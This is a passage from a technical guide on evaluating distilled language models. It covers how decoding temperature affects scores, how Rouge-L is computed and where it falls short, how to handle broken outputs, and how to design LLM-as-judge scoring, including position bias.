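With greedy decoding, the two students write identical text and get identical scores. At temperature 1, the less confident student samples something other than its most likely token about five times in 20 tokens, and the more confident student about twice. If the most likely tokens lead to good answers, the more confident student will usually have the higher Rouge-L, although both students have learned to rank tokens the same way. At temperature 0.5, the less confident student behaves almost like the more confident one at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature of a forward-KL student may therefore provide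 some of the benefit of reverse KL.

Real students differ in which tokens they rank first, and many departures are harmless synonyms, so the actual effect must be smaller. Factors other than confidence also affect the score. When Luong and colleagues distilled Qwen3 32B into Qwen3 4B, DRKL's output on SelfInst had 28.6% more entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) than reverse KL's, but its Rouge-L at temperature 1 was 0.97 points higher.

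The method of Li and colleagues, Adaptive Entropy Distillation (AED), raises the issue more sharply, because its training target is usually a more confident version of the teacher. They split reverse KL into a term that pulls the student towards the teacher's likely tokens and a term that keeps the student's probabilities spread out. AED gives these terms weights λ and 1 − λ, where

λ = 1 − (teacher's entropy) / log(vocabulary size)

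The ideal student then gives each token a probability proportional to p(v)^α, where p(v) is the teacher's probability and α = λ / (1 − λ). This is the same as running the teacher at temperature 1/α. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so if the teacher is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens, α is about 15 and the target for the first token is 0.998.

The AED student may not get close to that target. Li and colleagues report an average gap between student and teacher entropy of 0.33 for the GPT-2 student trained with AED and 0.40 for the one trained with reverse KL. They give the gap without its sign, so it doesn't show whether the student is more or less certain than its teacher. AED's average Rouge-L with GPT-2 is 21.6, against 18.1 for reverse KL. Greedy scores for both students would help show how much of this lead comes from sharper probabilities.

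### Do rankings change at other temperatures?

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* comes close to a direct test. It compares Qwen3 models before and after distillation on reasoning problems, at two decoding temperatures. In self-distillation, a version of the same model acts as the teacher. The scores are average accuracy over eight sampled answers:

| Model | Temperature | Before | After | Change |
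|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.6 | 33.96 | 35.31 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 38.12 | 36.67 | −1.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.7 | 48.54 | 50.00 | +1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.0 | 49.17 | 48.75 | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.6 | 75.42 | 65.83 | −9.59 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.0 | 76.04 | 66.77 | −9.27 |

The two small gains become losses at temperature 1, while the large loss hardly changes, so a lead of one or two points can depend on the temperature. The undistilled models score higher at temperature 1 here, so randomness does not always lower scores. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), however, Llama-2 7B's average score fell by 12.4% between greedy decoding and temperature 0.9.

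Mathematics benchmarks offer indirect evidence about forward and reverse KL. Researchers often report both the average accuracy of several sampled solutions and Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is correct. A student that only becomes more consistent should gain more in average accuracy than in Pass@k. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) finds this pattern with reverse KL, which consistently has higher average accuracy than forward KL, but roughly the same Pass@k when training on 128-token sequences and a lower Pass@k with 4,096-token sequences.

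The AED results are partly similar. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AED student averages 47.8% accuracy and the reverse-KL student 14.6%, a ratio of 3.3. With eight attempts per problem, the scores are 71.4% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.3. Ratios tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, but much of the single-attempt lead may still reflect greater consistency. The remaining 18-point lead suggests that the AED student also solves problems that the reverse-KL student rarely gets right.

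Ko and colleagues used greedy decoding for summarisation and translation, and their method, DISTILLM, still came first. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, their smallest student had a Rouge-L of 42.4, against 39.5 for word-level distillation. A good method can therefore keep its lead without sampling, although these tasks and models differ from those in the instruction-following tests.

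None of these experiments ranks several distillation methods on the five standard test sets at more than one temperature, so it is unclear how much the published ranking depends on using temperature 1. Using different settings for different methods in the same comparison is a worse problem. If Zhang and colleagues copied their MiniLLM scores from the original paper but generated their own students' answers greedily, the comparison may favour their method.

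Adding a greedy run takes little computation because it needs one answer per prompt instead of five. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) tests its models at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which would also suit distilled students. A method that leads at every temperature has probably improved the student's most likely answers, while one that leads only at temperature 1 may mostly have made the student more confident. However, greedy decoding can make repetition worse, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

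Two evaluations can both use a related setting, top-p, and still sample very differently. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) evaluates its models at temperature 1 with top-p 0.7. At that setting, a token with a probability of 0.75 is the only candidate, so both students in the illustration would write exactly their greedy answer. Li and colleagues set top-p to 1, which removes no tokens.

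Distillation papers also use "temperature" for a training setting that softens the probabilities before the program compares teacher and student. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) studies this setting. Changing it produces a different student, while changing the decoding temperature only affects how the same student generates text.

### Truncated, empty and repeated answers

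Before scoring anything, the tester should look for answers that failed in ways unrelated to their content.

Truncated answers are those that reach the token limit before the student ends them, so their scores depend on the limit. Suppose a student reproduces a 30-word reference perfectly and then rambles. Its Rouge-L is 14.0 if the limit stops it after 400 words, but 46.2 if the limit stops it after 100. A low limit therefore inflates the scores of students that fail to end their answers. Luong and colleagues print an example from a student that only had to report one remark by a girl called Sarah about a party. It generated a long scene with a poker game and a red puppet, and the printed text breaks off in mid-sentence.

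Empty answers score 0. If 5% of a student's answers are empty and the rest average 25, its overall score is 23.75. This 1.25-point loss is almost as large as the smallest MiniLLM student's lead over the SFT baseline on DollyEval. Empty answers can come from the student itself, since the uncorrected MiniLLM objective favours short outputs, or from a bug such as a wrong end marker.

A student's repetition takes two forms, looping on one phrase and copying the prompt. When Gu and colleagues removed the teacher's probabilities from MiniLLM's sampling, a student asked to list a product's attributes returned the product title almost unchanged.

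Averages over a whole test set can hide these failures. In the LLaMA answers to DollyEval, about 99% of four-word sequences are distinct for both MiniLLM and its teacher. Over all 2,500 answers, MiniLLM has only about 590 more repeats than the teacher, and two answers that loop for 512 tokens could produce more than that. It is better to check each answer separately:

1. Record whether the answer ended with an end marker or reached the limit.
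2. Count answers that contain no words after removing spaces and special markers.
3. Compare the student's answer lengths with those of the references, looking at the longest and shortest as well as the average.
4. Flag answers in which fewer than, say, half of the four-word sequences are distinct, and answers that mostly copy the input.
5. Read about 20 flagged answers and 20 random ones from each student.

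If a bug caused the broken answers, the tester should fix it and regenerate the answers for every student. If the student model produced them, they must stay in the average, because deleting them would favor the student that fails most often. Publishing the failure rates next to the scores lets readers see whether a method gives better answers or just fewer broken ones.

### Settings to publish

A paper should give enough detail for someone else to generate comparable answers:

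- the exact prompt wrapper or chat template, including its treatment of prompts without an input
- whether reasoning was on, and how the tester removed the reasoning passage
- decoding temperature, top-p, top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) and any penalty for repetition
- the token limit, whether it includes the prompt, and which markers end an answer
- the generation seeds, the number of answers per prompt, and the software version, hardware and batch size, since the same seed can give different text when these change
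- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, the number of candidates for each method, and the score of the final checkpoint
- greedy scores for every student, next to the scores at temperature 1
- the shares of truncated, empty and repetitive answers for each student
- the generated answers themselves, so that others can rescore them without running the models
- which baseline scores come from new runs and which from earlier papers

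## Computing Rouge-L

A program scores each of the model's answers against its reference answer and averages the scores over the test set. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced Rouge-L as one of several formulas for scoring machine-written summaries against human-written ones. The L stands for "longest common subsequence".

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is any selection of its words in their original order, with or without gaps. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest subsequence that both contain. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in the same order, so the LCS length is 3. A second candidate, "the gunman kill police", contains the same words as the first, but its LCS with the reference is "the gunman", with a length of only 2, because "police" comes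 last.

A third candidate, "the gunman police killed", has all four words of the reference, but their longest common subsequence is only two words long. The pairs "the gunman" and "police killed" both match the reference but appear in the wrong order, so only one of them can count.

A program finds the LCS by filling in a table. Each cell holds the LCS of the words up to that point in both texts. If the row word and the column word match, the program adds 1 to the value diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise it copies the larger of the value above and the value to the left. Anything outside the table counts as 0. Here a reference list of cities runs across the top, and an answer in the wrong order runs down the side:

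| | Belfast | Cardiff | Edinburgh | and | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edinburgh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cardiff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Belfast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the result, an LCS of 2. It consists of "and" plus one city before it.

### Precision, recall and F1

The LCS alone would favour long texts, so Rouge-L combines the two shares introduced earlier, which are called precision and recall. With m words in the reference and n in the answer:

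Precision = LCS / n

Recall = LCS / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Papers usually report Rouge-L as an F1 score multiplied by 100. In Lin's general formula, a weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and setting β to 1 gives F1. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarisation systems, used a β so large that only recall mattered. This is reasonable when all summaries are about the same length, but without a length limit, a model could raise its recall by writing more.

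For a full example, take the question about cities in the United Kingdom, with the 12-word reference "The cities listed in alphabetical order are Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh and London". The table scores five possible answers:

| Answer | Correct? | n | LCS | Precision | Recall | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London | Yes | 4 | 4 | 100 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| London, Edinburgh, Cardiff, Belfast | No | 4 | 1 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
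| In alphabetical order, the cities are Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh and London | Yes | 11 | 9 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| The cities listed in alphabetical order are London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast | No | 12 | 9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The cities listed in alphabetical order are Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Dublin | No | 12 | 11 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

Rouge-L ranks the two bare lists correctly, giving the correct order four times the score of the reverse. But the fourth answer makes the same mistake as the second and scores 75.0, because its first seven words repeat the reference. The highest-scoring answer names a city in another country.

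Against the one-word reference "Vermeer", the answer "Johannes Vermeer" scores 66.7, and a 49-word answer that includes the name once scores 4.0.

Gu and colleagues describe Rouge-L as a way "to measure the precision of the model generation". They probably mean precision in the everyday sense, since the code most researchers use reports F1. The correct bare list would score 100 on precision but 50 on F1. Their paper gives no formula, so anyone trying to reproduce its scores would need to check the released code to see which variant it uses.

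### Settings that change the score

The program's settings, not the formula, determine what counts as a word and when two words match. Each row below shows how one setting changes the score of a single answer.

| Setting | Answer | Score one way | Score the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | The correct bare list of cities | Removed: 50.0 | Left attached to words: 37.5 |
| Capital letters | "In alphabetical order, the cities are ..." | Ignored: 78.3 | Counted: 69.6 |
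| Stemming | "police kill the gunman" | Off: 75.0 | On: 100 |
| Line breaks | The reversed list, one city per line | Ignored: 12.5 | Treated as sentence ends: 50.0 |
| Two references, "Vermeer" and "Johannes Vermeer" | "Johannes Vermeer" | Average: 83.3 | Best match: 100 |

The first row depends on the tokenizer, which here means the rule for splitting text into words. If it splits only at spaces, "Edinburgh," with a comma and "Edinburgh" without one count as different words.

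Stemming removes endings such as "-ing" and "-ment", so that "killed" matches "kill". Hugging Face's widely used wrapper for Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022) leaves stemming off by default, but the package's own usage examples turn it on. Two teams can therefore get different scores from the same underlying code.

Google's package has two versions of Rouge-L that handle line breaks differently. `rougeL` ignores them, while `rougeLsum` treats each line as a sentence. `rougeLsum` compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and counts the reference words that match in at least one comparison. If a student prints each city on its own line, every line matches one word and the order of the cities no longer affects the score. Hugging Face's wrapper returns both versions by default, so it is easy to copy the wrong one into a results table. The mistake matters more here than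 for summaries written as one paragraph, because answers to instructions often contain lists.

When an item has several references, Lin uses the one that gives the highest score. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, another implementation, also takes the best match unless the user chooses the average. This setting affects S-NI, which stores a list of acceptable outputs for each item. A script that reads only the first output will give lower scores than one that takes the best match from the whole list.

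Rouge-L scores also depend on the library. According to Google, some other Python versions give different results from Lin's original program. Google's package reproduces the original except for a few options, such as removing very common words before matching. By default, Hugging Face's wrapper returns the median of the averages from many random resamplings of the items, rather than the plain average, so the last decimal can change from run to run. Setting `use_aggregator` to false returns each item's score, which the tester can average exactly and use to compare two students item by item.

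Any of these settings is acceptable, but a paper should name the package and version, and state whether it used F1 and stemming, whether it used `rougeL` or `rougeLsum`, and how it handled punctuation and multiple references. Scoring every student with the same script removes most of the settings' effect on comparisons within a paper, but not all of it, since a student that often prints lists gains more from `rougeLsum` than one that writes sentences.

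### Reasons to use it

Rouge-L takes little compute. Comparing a 50-word answer with a 50-word reference requires a table of 2,500 cells, so scoring all 2,500 sampled answers to DollyEval takes roughly six million simple steps, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Lin also wanted to reduce human work, since even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of DUC would have required more than 3,000 hours. Rouge-L is also repeatable, because anyone with the answers, references and settings can recompute a score years later, whereas a company can withdraw or change a model used as a judge.

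It also catches a student that has collapsed. Gu and colleagues removed the three stabilising techniques from MiniLLM's training one at a time, using the smallest GPT-2 student:

| Training | Rouge-L on DollyEval |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 24.6 |
| Without the correction for length | 14.7 |
| Without mixing in the teacher's probabilities | 20.4 |
| Without the technique that reduces random variation in the training signal | 23.7 |

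Removing the first technique lowered the students' scores by 9.9 points, and removing the second lowered them by 4.2. In both cases, students produced the short or repetitive output described earlier. Removing the third lowered scores by only 0.9 points, so Rouge-L clearly separated the students with this problem from those without it. What a 0.9-point drop means for someone reading the answers is much less clear.

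A further argument concerns the alternatives. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on how much a model's answers change when a prompt is reworded, chose Rouge-L as the main score over rank classification accuracy. That method gives the model a fixed list of possible answers and checks whether it assigns the highest probability to the right one. Sadrieh gives four reasons against relying on it:

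- Users don't supply a list of candidate answers, so the test doesn't resemble real use.
- The right option can stay slightly ahead of the others while the text that the model would actually write changes a lot.
- Capable models soon get close to the maximum, which leaves little room to compare methods.
- Tasks such as summarisation have no list of candidates.

These are good reasons to score generated text, and they apply to distillation too, since a student can rank four options correctly and still ramble when it has to write. However, the first three reasons support exact matching or a judge just as well as Rouge-L. Sadrieh's test tasks also differ from most of Dolly's. They include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and identifying which sense of a word is meant, where there are few right answers and word matching works best. The thesis reports rank accuracy alongside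 Rouge-L on these tasks, which is a sensible precaution.

### Does it agree with people?

Most distillation papers don't test Rouge-L against human ratings. They rely on earlier work, and the earlier work supports less than its reputation suggests.

Lin compared Rouge scores with human scores from DUC 2001, 2002 and 2003. Each comparison involved between 6 and 18 summarisation systems, with summaries of about 10 to 400 words. Lin averaged each system's Rouge scores and calculated how well they correlated with its average human scores. The human judges had measured content coverage, which is how much of a single human-written summary's content also appeared in the system's summary. Agreement with their scores supports using Rouge-L as a cheap substitute for human judges who compare a text with a reference, but a user who asks a chatbot for advice has no reference in mind.

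Researchers who use Rouge-L for instruction following usually cite *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the source of the S-NI test set. The team needed one score for many different tasks and chose Rouge-L because it applies to any text. They report that, on the classification tasks, the ranking of models by Rouge-L correlates well with the ranking by accuracy. In a human evaluation, raters found the output of Tk-Instruct, the team's own 11-billion-parameter model, at least as good as the reference for 77% of the test items.

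*Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023) then adopted Rouge-L, citing Wang and colleagues for the claim that it "aligns well with human evaluation". Gu and colleagues cite the same work only to claim that Rouge-L is a better guide to human preference than validation loss, which is a poor guide.

The check against accuracy also applies poorly to distillation papers, because classification references are usually short labels, which the length filter removes. Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, by 9.9 Rouge-L points across the 119 English test tasks. A measure that correctly ranks models this far apart may still be unable to rank two students from the same base model whose scores differ by one point.

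*References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent and discouraging evidence from summarisation. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres on a scale of 1 to 5, for qualities including coherence and relevance. Each document had four summaries by language models and five by people. Across individual summaries, the automatic scores correlated weakly or not at all with the human ratings. The correlation was somewhat higher on an older set of 100 news articles, with outputs from 16 systems that predate today's language models. On that older set, correlations were generally higher when comparing the average scores of whole systems, which is closer to what a distillation paper does, but many were still only weak to moderate when each article had one or very few references.

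One likely reason is that good models now write better answers than the references. The raters gave Claude 3.5 an average of 4.75 for coherence and the human writers 4.54. If an answer is better than the reference, making it more like the reference won't improve it. This matters more for a student from a 2025 model family such as Qwen3 than for a GPT-2 student, whose answers are usually much worse than Dolly's. Rouge-L may therefore have suited the models in the original 2023 procedure better than it suits many that researchers now distil.

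The final test of a text is whether it helps someone do a job, not how well it scores on Rouge or in human ratings. In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) knew of no solid evidence that Rouge predicts real-world usefulness. Rouge predicted usefulness poorly in one student project Reiter describes, and the little earlier research Reiter knew of had not found good correlations either.

Counting shared words can still be useful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2024) also found that traditional measures fall short, but the simple word-overlap measures it used instead correlated highly with human judgement. Such measures suit factual questions because a correct answer nearly always has to contain certain words, whereas a response to an open request for advice or a story does not.

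### One reference among many good answers

A prompt usually has many good answers, and a test set stores one or a few of them. Another careful writer could have answered the cities question with just the four names. Changing the reference reverses the ranking of two answers from the earlier table:

| Answer | Full-sentence reference | Bare-list reference | Best of both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
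| Correct bare list | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Full sentence, wrong order | 75.0 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

The wrong answer scores 25 points higher than the correct one when the full sentence is the only reference, but the correct answer scores 87.5 points higher when the bare list is the only reference. With both references, the correct answer scores higher whether the tester takes each answer's best score or its average.

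Casola and colleagues measured how often this happens with real references. They used three collections in which several people had summarised the same documents. For each document they picked one reference at random and scored every model against it, then ranked the models by average score. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings in pairs with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For Rouge, the average correlation ranged from very weak to moderate on two of the three collections. Some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated, so two equally reasonable sets of references could lead to opposite conclusions about which model was better.

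The third collection was an exception, with average correlations above 0.7. Its summaries were limited to 75 characters, and the team suspects this limit explains the stability.

Rouge became more stable with more references. On the news articles, Rouge with the best-match rule needed 5 to 10 references per article to be as stable as BERTScore with one. BERTScore compares numerical representations of word meaning instead of the words themselves. Averaging over the references was more stable than taking the best match, and with more than three references, averaged Rouge-L was more stable than BERTScore on these articles. For data with only one reference, Casola and colleagues recommend a measure based on a trained model, or METEOR, an older measure that needs less computation and also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.

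These results probably exaggerate the danger for the larger distillation test sets, because the news collection has only 100 articles and random effects shrink as the number of items grows. Suppose replacing a reference with another good one changes the gap between two students by about 10 points on a typical item, in a random direction. The average gap would then typically move by 1.1 points on the 80 questions of VicunaEval, 0.6 on the 252 tasks of SelfInst and 0.1 on 5,000 items from UnNI. On VicunaEval, the choice of references alone could produce a difference as large as many that papers report.

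If the references in a test set share a style, a student that happens to write in that style gains a little Rouge-L on every item, and adding more items doesn't remove the advantage. ChatGPT's references in VicunaEval may share a style, and so may the Databricks employees' references in DollyEval. Collecting a second reference from a different source for about 100 items would show whether a student's lead depends on matching the references' style.

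### How length affects the score

The LCS can't be longer than the shorter of the two texts, so a difference in length limits the score whatever the answer contains. An answer three times as long as the reference, or a third as long, can't have a Rouge-L above 50. A student can therefore improve its score just by learning how long the references usually are, which fine-tuning on Dolly teaches it for DollyEval.

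The effect of a few more words depends on the score that the answer already has. Let p be the chance that one extra word lengthens the LCS. The expected score rises if

2 × (LCS + p) / (m + n + 1) > 2 × LCS / (m + n)

which simplifies to p > LCS / (m + n), or half the current F1. For an answer with a Rouge-L of 28, an extra word pays off on average if its chance of extending the match is above 14%. Words such as "the" and "of" can often reach that. For an answer at 80, the chance has to be above 40%. Scores in distillation papers are mostly low, so a somewhat longer answer made of common words can score higher without saying anything more. For this reason, the average answer length of each student belongs next to its Rouge-L.

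### Why scores of 15 to 40 are normal

The teachers in the original procedure averaged between 14.3 and 38.5, depending on the model and the test set. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher averaged 29.7 on DollyEval, but this doesn't mean that only 30% of its answers were correct. Casola and colleagues scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same document and got average Rouge-L scores of 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 on the three collections. Open questions allow at least as much freedom in wording as summarization does, so a student could write excellent answers and still average below 30.

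Low scores are no easier to interpret, because unrelated English sentences share common words. "The rivers in the north of England are long and cold" is irrelevant to the question about cities, but it scores 34.8 against the full-sentence reference because "the", "in", "are" and "and" appear in both in the same order. That is higher than the LLaMA teacher's average on DollyEval, although the sentence was written to make this point and most irrelevant answers would score lower.

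Rouge-L scores can be compared only between models tested on the same items, with the same references and settings. The zero point and the practical maximum differ between test sets, so a score of 17 on VicunaEval and 35 on S-NI does not mean the student is twice as good at the S-NI tasks. Even within one test set, a rise from 20 to 25 does not mean the answers became 25% better.

Rouge-L scores are easier to interpret alongside simple baselines and a human score. Wang and colleagues included two baselines that use no language model. One copies the input, and the other copies the output of a randomly chosen example. Copying the input does well on tasks such as grammar correction, where the right output is nearly identical to the input. For a distillation test set, the tester can score a copy of each prompt and then score each reference against the reference of a different item. A student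 can reach the higher of these two results without answering anything. To get a human score for comparison, a second person can answer 50 of the prompts without seeing the references. If that person averages 31 and the student 29, closing the two-point gap is a poor goal for further training.

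## Scoring answers with a language model as judge

A list of British cities that included Dublin scored 91.7 on Rouge-L. A capable language model would probably notice the error, and it would also accept a correct list in any reasonable wording. Most distillation papers therefore report a model judge's score alongside Rouge-L. But two papers that report "GPT-4 feedback" may have shown GPT-4 different texts and calculated the score differently. Judges' scores also depend on things other than quality, such as which answer comes first.

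### Four designs in use

Gu and colleagues put the student's answer and the reference into one prompt and have GPT-4 rate both. Ko and colleagues mostly follow this procedure but have GPT-4 rate one answer at a time. In *DISTILLLENS*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) train students to imitate the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its output. They have the smaller GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the reference. In *KETCHUP*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) distil with reinforcement learning and have a judge choose between the outputs of two students. They did this for summarisation and translation, but the design would work equally well on the five standard test sets.

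| | Judge | Texts in one call | Judge's output | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Student's answer and reference | Two ratings, 1 to 10 | Ratio of totals × 100 |
| Ko and colleagues | GPT-4 | One answer | One rating, 1 to 10 | Ratio of totals × 100 |
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Student's answer and reference | One rating, 1 to 10 | Average of (rating − 1) / 9 × 100 |
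| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Two students' outputs | The label of the better one | Share of comparisons won |

Gu and colleagues' prompt attributes both texts to "two AI assistants" and doesn't identify either as the reference. GPT-4 has to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, writing the two numbers before explaining them. Since a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can't improve the ratings. Gu and colleagues also instruct GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, but they don't mention a second call with the order reversed.

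Ko and colleagues replaced this prompt with a more popular one from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and most later work cites that paper for the use of judges. The MT-Bench prompt adds depth and creativity to the criteria and requires a short explanation before the rating. The reference is not included in the prompt when GPT-4 rates the student's answer. GPT-4 rates the reference separately, and Ko and colleagues then divide the totals as Gu and colleagues do.

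Dhakal and colleagues' prompt labels the reference "Ground Truth", lists four criteria (accuracy, completeness, hallucination, and tone or format), and describes what the ratings mean. For example, an answer that captures the gist but misses important nuances or adds "significant fluff" gets a 4 or 5, and one that is accurate with minor omissions gets a 6 or 7. A 10 requires an answer equivalent to the reference "(or better)". GPT-4o-mini writes two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating.

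Fan and colleagues compare each method with a student trained by ordinary KL distillation. The judge writes one sentence comparing the two outputs and then names the better one, using separate prompts for overall quality, informativeness and coherence. The coherence prompts mistakenly tell the judge to begin its comparison with the word "Informativeness". This may have had no effect, but readers can find the mistake only because the paper prints all the prompts in full.

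### When the judge should see the reference

A reference answer helps most when the judge might not find the right answer on its own. One VicunaEval question asks for f(2) when f(x) = 5x³ − 2x + 3. A judge that sees a correct reference only has to check whether the student also arrived at 39. Zheng and colleagues tested this on answers to mathematics questions. GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and 3 with a reference answer in the prompt. Today's judges are much better at arithmetic than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the same problem can arise with obscure facts, or when a team uses a small judge to save money.

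The same instruction does harm when the reference is wrong. The SelfInst item that asks for a bash command has a line of Python as its reference, so `head -n 10 f` is a correct answer that doesn't match it. The first criterion of Dhakal and colleagues is whether the response contains the same factual information as the ground truth, and a judge that applies it literally must mark this answer down. The single-answer prompt avoids the problem. In the joint prompt of Gu and colleagues, the judge can give the reference the lower rating.

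Open-ended requests are also hard to judge against a reference, because two good poems about autumn may have nothing in common. A sensible compromise is to show the judge the reference for every item, describe it as one possible answer that may contain mistakes, and tell the judge to accept different content where the instruction allows it.

### Turning ratings into a score

Suppose a judge rates the student's answer 4 and the reference answer 8. The ratio of the two ratings is 4 / 8, or 50%. The formula of Dhakal and colleagues uses only the student's rating and gives (4 − 1) / 9, or 33%. Multiplying the student's rating by ten gives 40. Papers report all three kinds of score on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 100.

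| Raw rating of the answer | Ratio, reference rated 8 | (raw − 1) / 9 | Raw × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 77.8 | 80 |
| 10 | 125 | 100 | 100 |

The first row matters for weak students because the lowest possible rating is 1, so a student that always writes nonsense still has a judge ratio of 12.5 if the references average 8. Only the second formula gives such a student a zero. The ratio also has no fixed maximum, since a student can score higher than the references.

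The share of the teacher's quality that a student keeps also depends on the formula. If the teacher's answers average 3 and the student's average 2, the student keeps 67% of the teacher's judge ratio but only 50% of the teacher's score under the second formula. The share of the gap between the SFT baseline and the teacher that a method closes is a safer measure, because it is the same under all the formulas in the table as long as the reference's average rating stays fixed. Each formula is then a linear function of the average raw rating.

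There is some evidence of how much the scoring design can matter in practice. The GPT-2 1.5B teachers of Gu and colleagues and Ko and colleagues have similar Rouge-L scores, but their judge ratios are far apart:

| Judge ratio of the GPT-2 1.5B teacher | DollyEval | SelfInst | VicunaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 58.4 | 42.9 | 48.6 |
| Ko and colleagues | 44.9 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

The change of prompt is the most likely cause, though the two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-4. A model with a judge ratio of 45 in one paper can therefore be as good as a model with a ratio of 58 in another.

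### A ratio of totals is not an average of ratios

Someone who tries to reproduce a judge ratio might compute a ratio for each item and average those, instead of dividing one total by the other. The two methods can give very different results:

| Item | Student | Reference | Ratio for the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 75 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| 3, with a faulty reference | 8 | 2 | 400 |
| All three | Total 18 | Total 18 | Average 175 |

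The ratio of totals is 100 and the average of ratios is 175. Without the third item, both are 62.5. Writing s for the student's rating and r for the reference's, the connection is

Σ s / Σ r = Σ (r / Σ r) × (s / r)

The ratio of totals is therefore an average of the item ratios, weighted by each reference's share of all the reference points. An item with a low-rated reference gets little weight, whereas in an ordinary average it counts as much as any other item, and its ratio can be as high as 1,000. The ratio of totals is the better choice, but one low-rated reference in three still raised it from 62.5 to 100 here. A handful of low-rated references in several hundred would have a small effect.

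With the joint prompt, GPT-4 rates the reference again beside each student's answer, and it may rate the reference higher when that answer is poor. Suppose the reference gets an 8 beside student A's answer, which gets a 6, and a 9 beside student B's, which gets a 5. The ratios are 75.0% and 55.6%, a gap of 19.4 points. If the reference rating had stayed at 8, the gap would have been 12.5 points. Anyone using the joint prompt should publish the average reference rating for each student, so that readers can see whether it changed.

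Single-answer grading removes this problem if the tester rates each reference once and uses that rating for every student. The denominator is then constant, so ranking students by judge ratio gives the same order as ranking them by average raw rating. The raw average is easier to interpret in that case, so there is little reason to compute the ratio.

### Order

Judges that compare two answers often favour the one in a particular position. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 compare answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with answers from ChatGPT on the 80 VicunaEval questions, using a prompt much like that of Gu and colleagues. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions.

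The effect was much smaller when the two models differed more in quality. Reversing the order changed only 4 of 80 verdicts between Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B. The effect is therefore a problem for distillation research, where the students being compared usually start from the same base model and differ only slightly.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar tendency when they tested judges on pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. It favoured the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. The older Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% of cases.

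The remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and combine the results. Suppose the first position adds half a point to a rating and the second takes half a point away. A student whose answers deserve a 5, next to references that deserve an 8, would get these judge ratios:

| Order | Student | Reference | Judge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student first | 5.5 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Student second | 4.5 | 8.5 | 52.9 |
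| Both, totals added | 10 | 16 | 62.5 |

Adding the totals gives the correct ratio, 5 / 8. If the tester always puts the student second, every student's score drops, and the ranking may stay the same. But Wang and colleagues' results on fair evaluation suggest that order matters more when two answers are close in quality. A strong student's answers are closer to the references, so its score could drop more than a weak student's.

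Fan and colleagues go a step further and ask four times per pair. Judges can also favour a label, such as "A" over "B", so the team crosses both orders with both ways of assigning the labels:

| Query | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method, labelled A | Baseline, labelled B |
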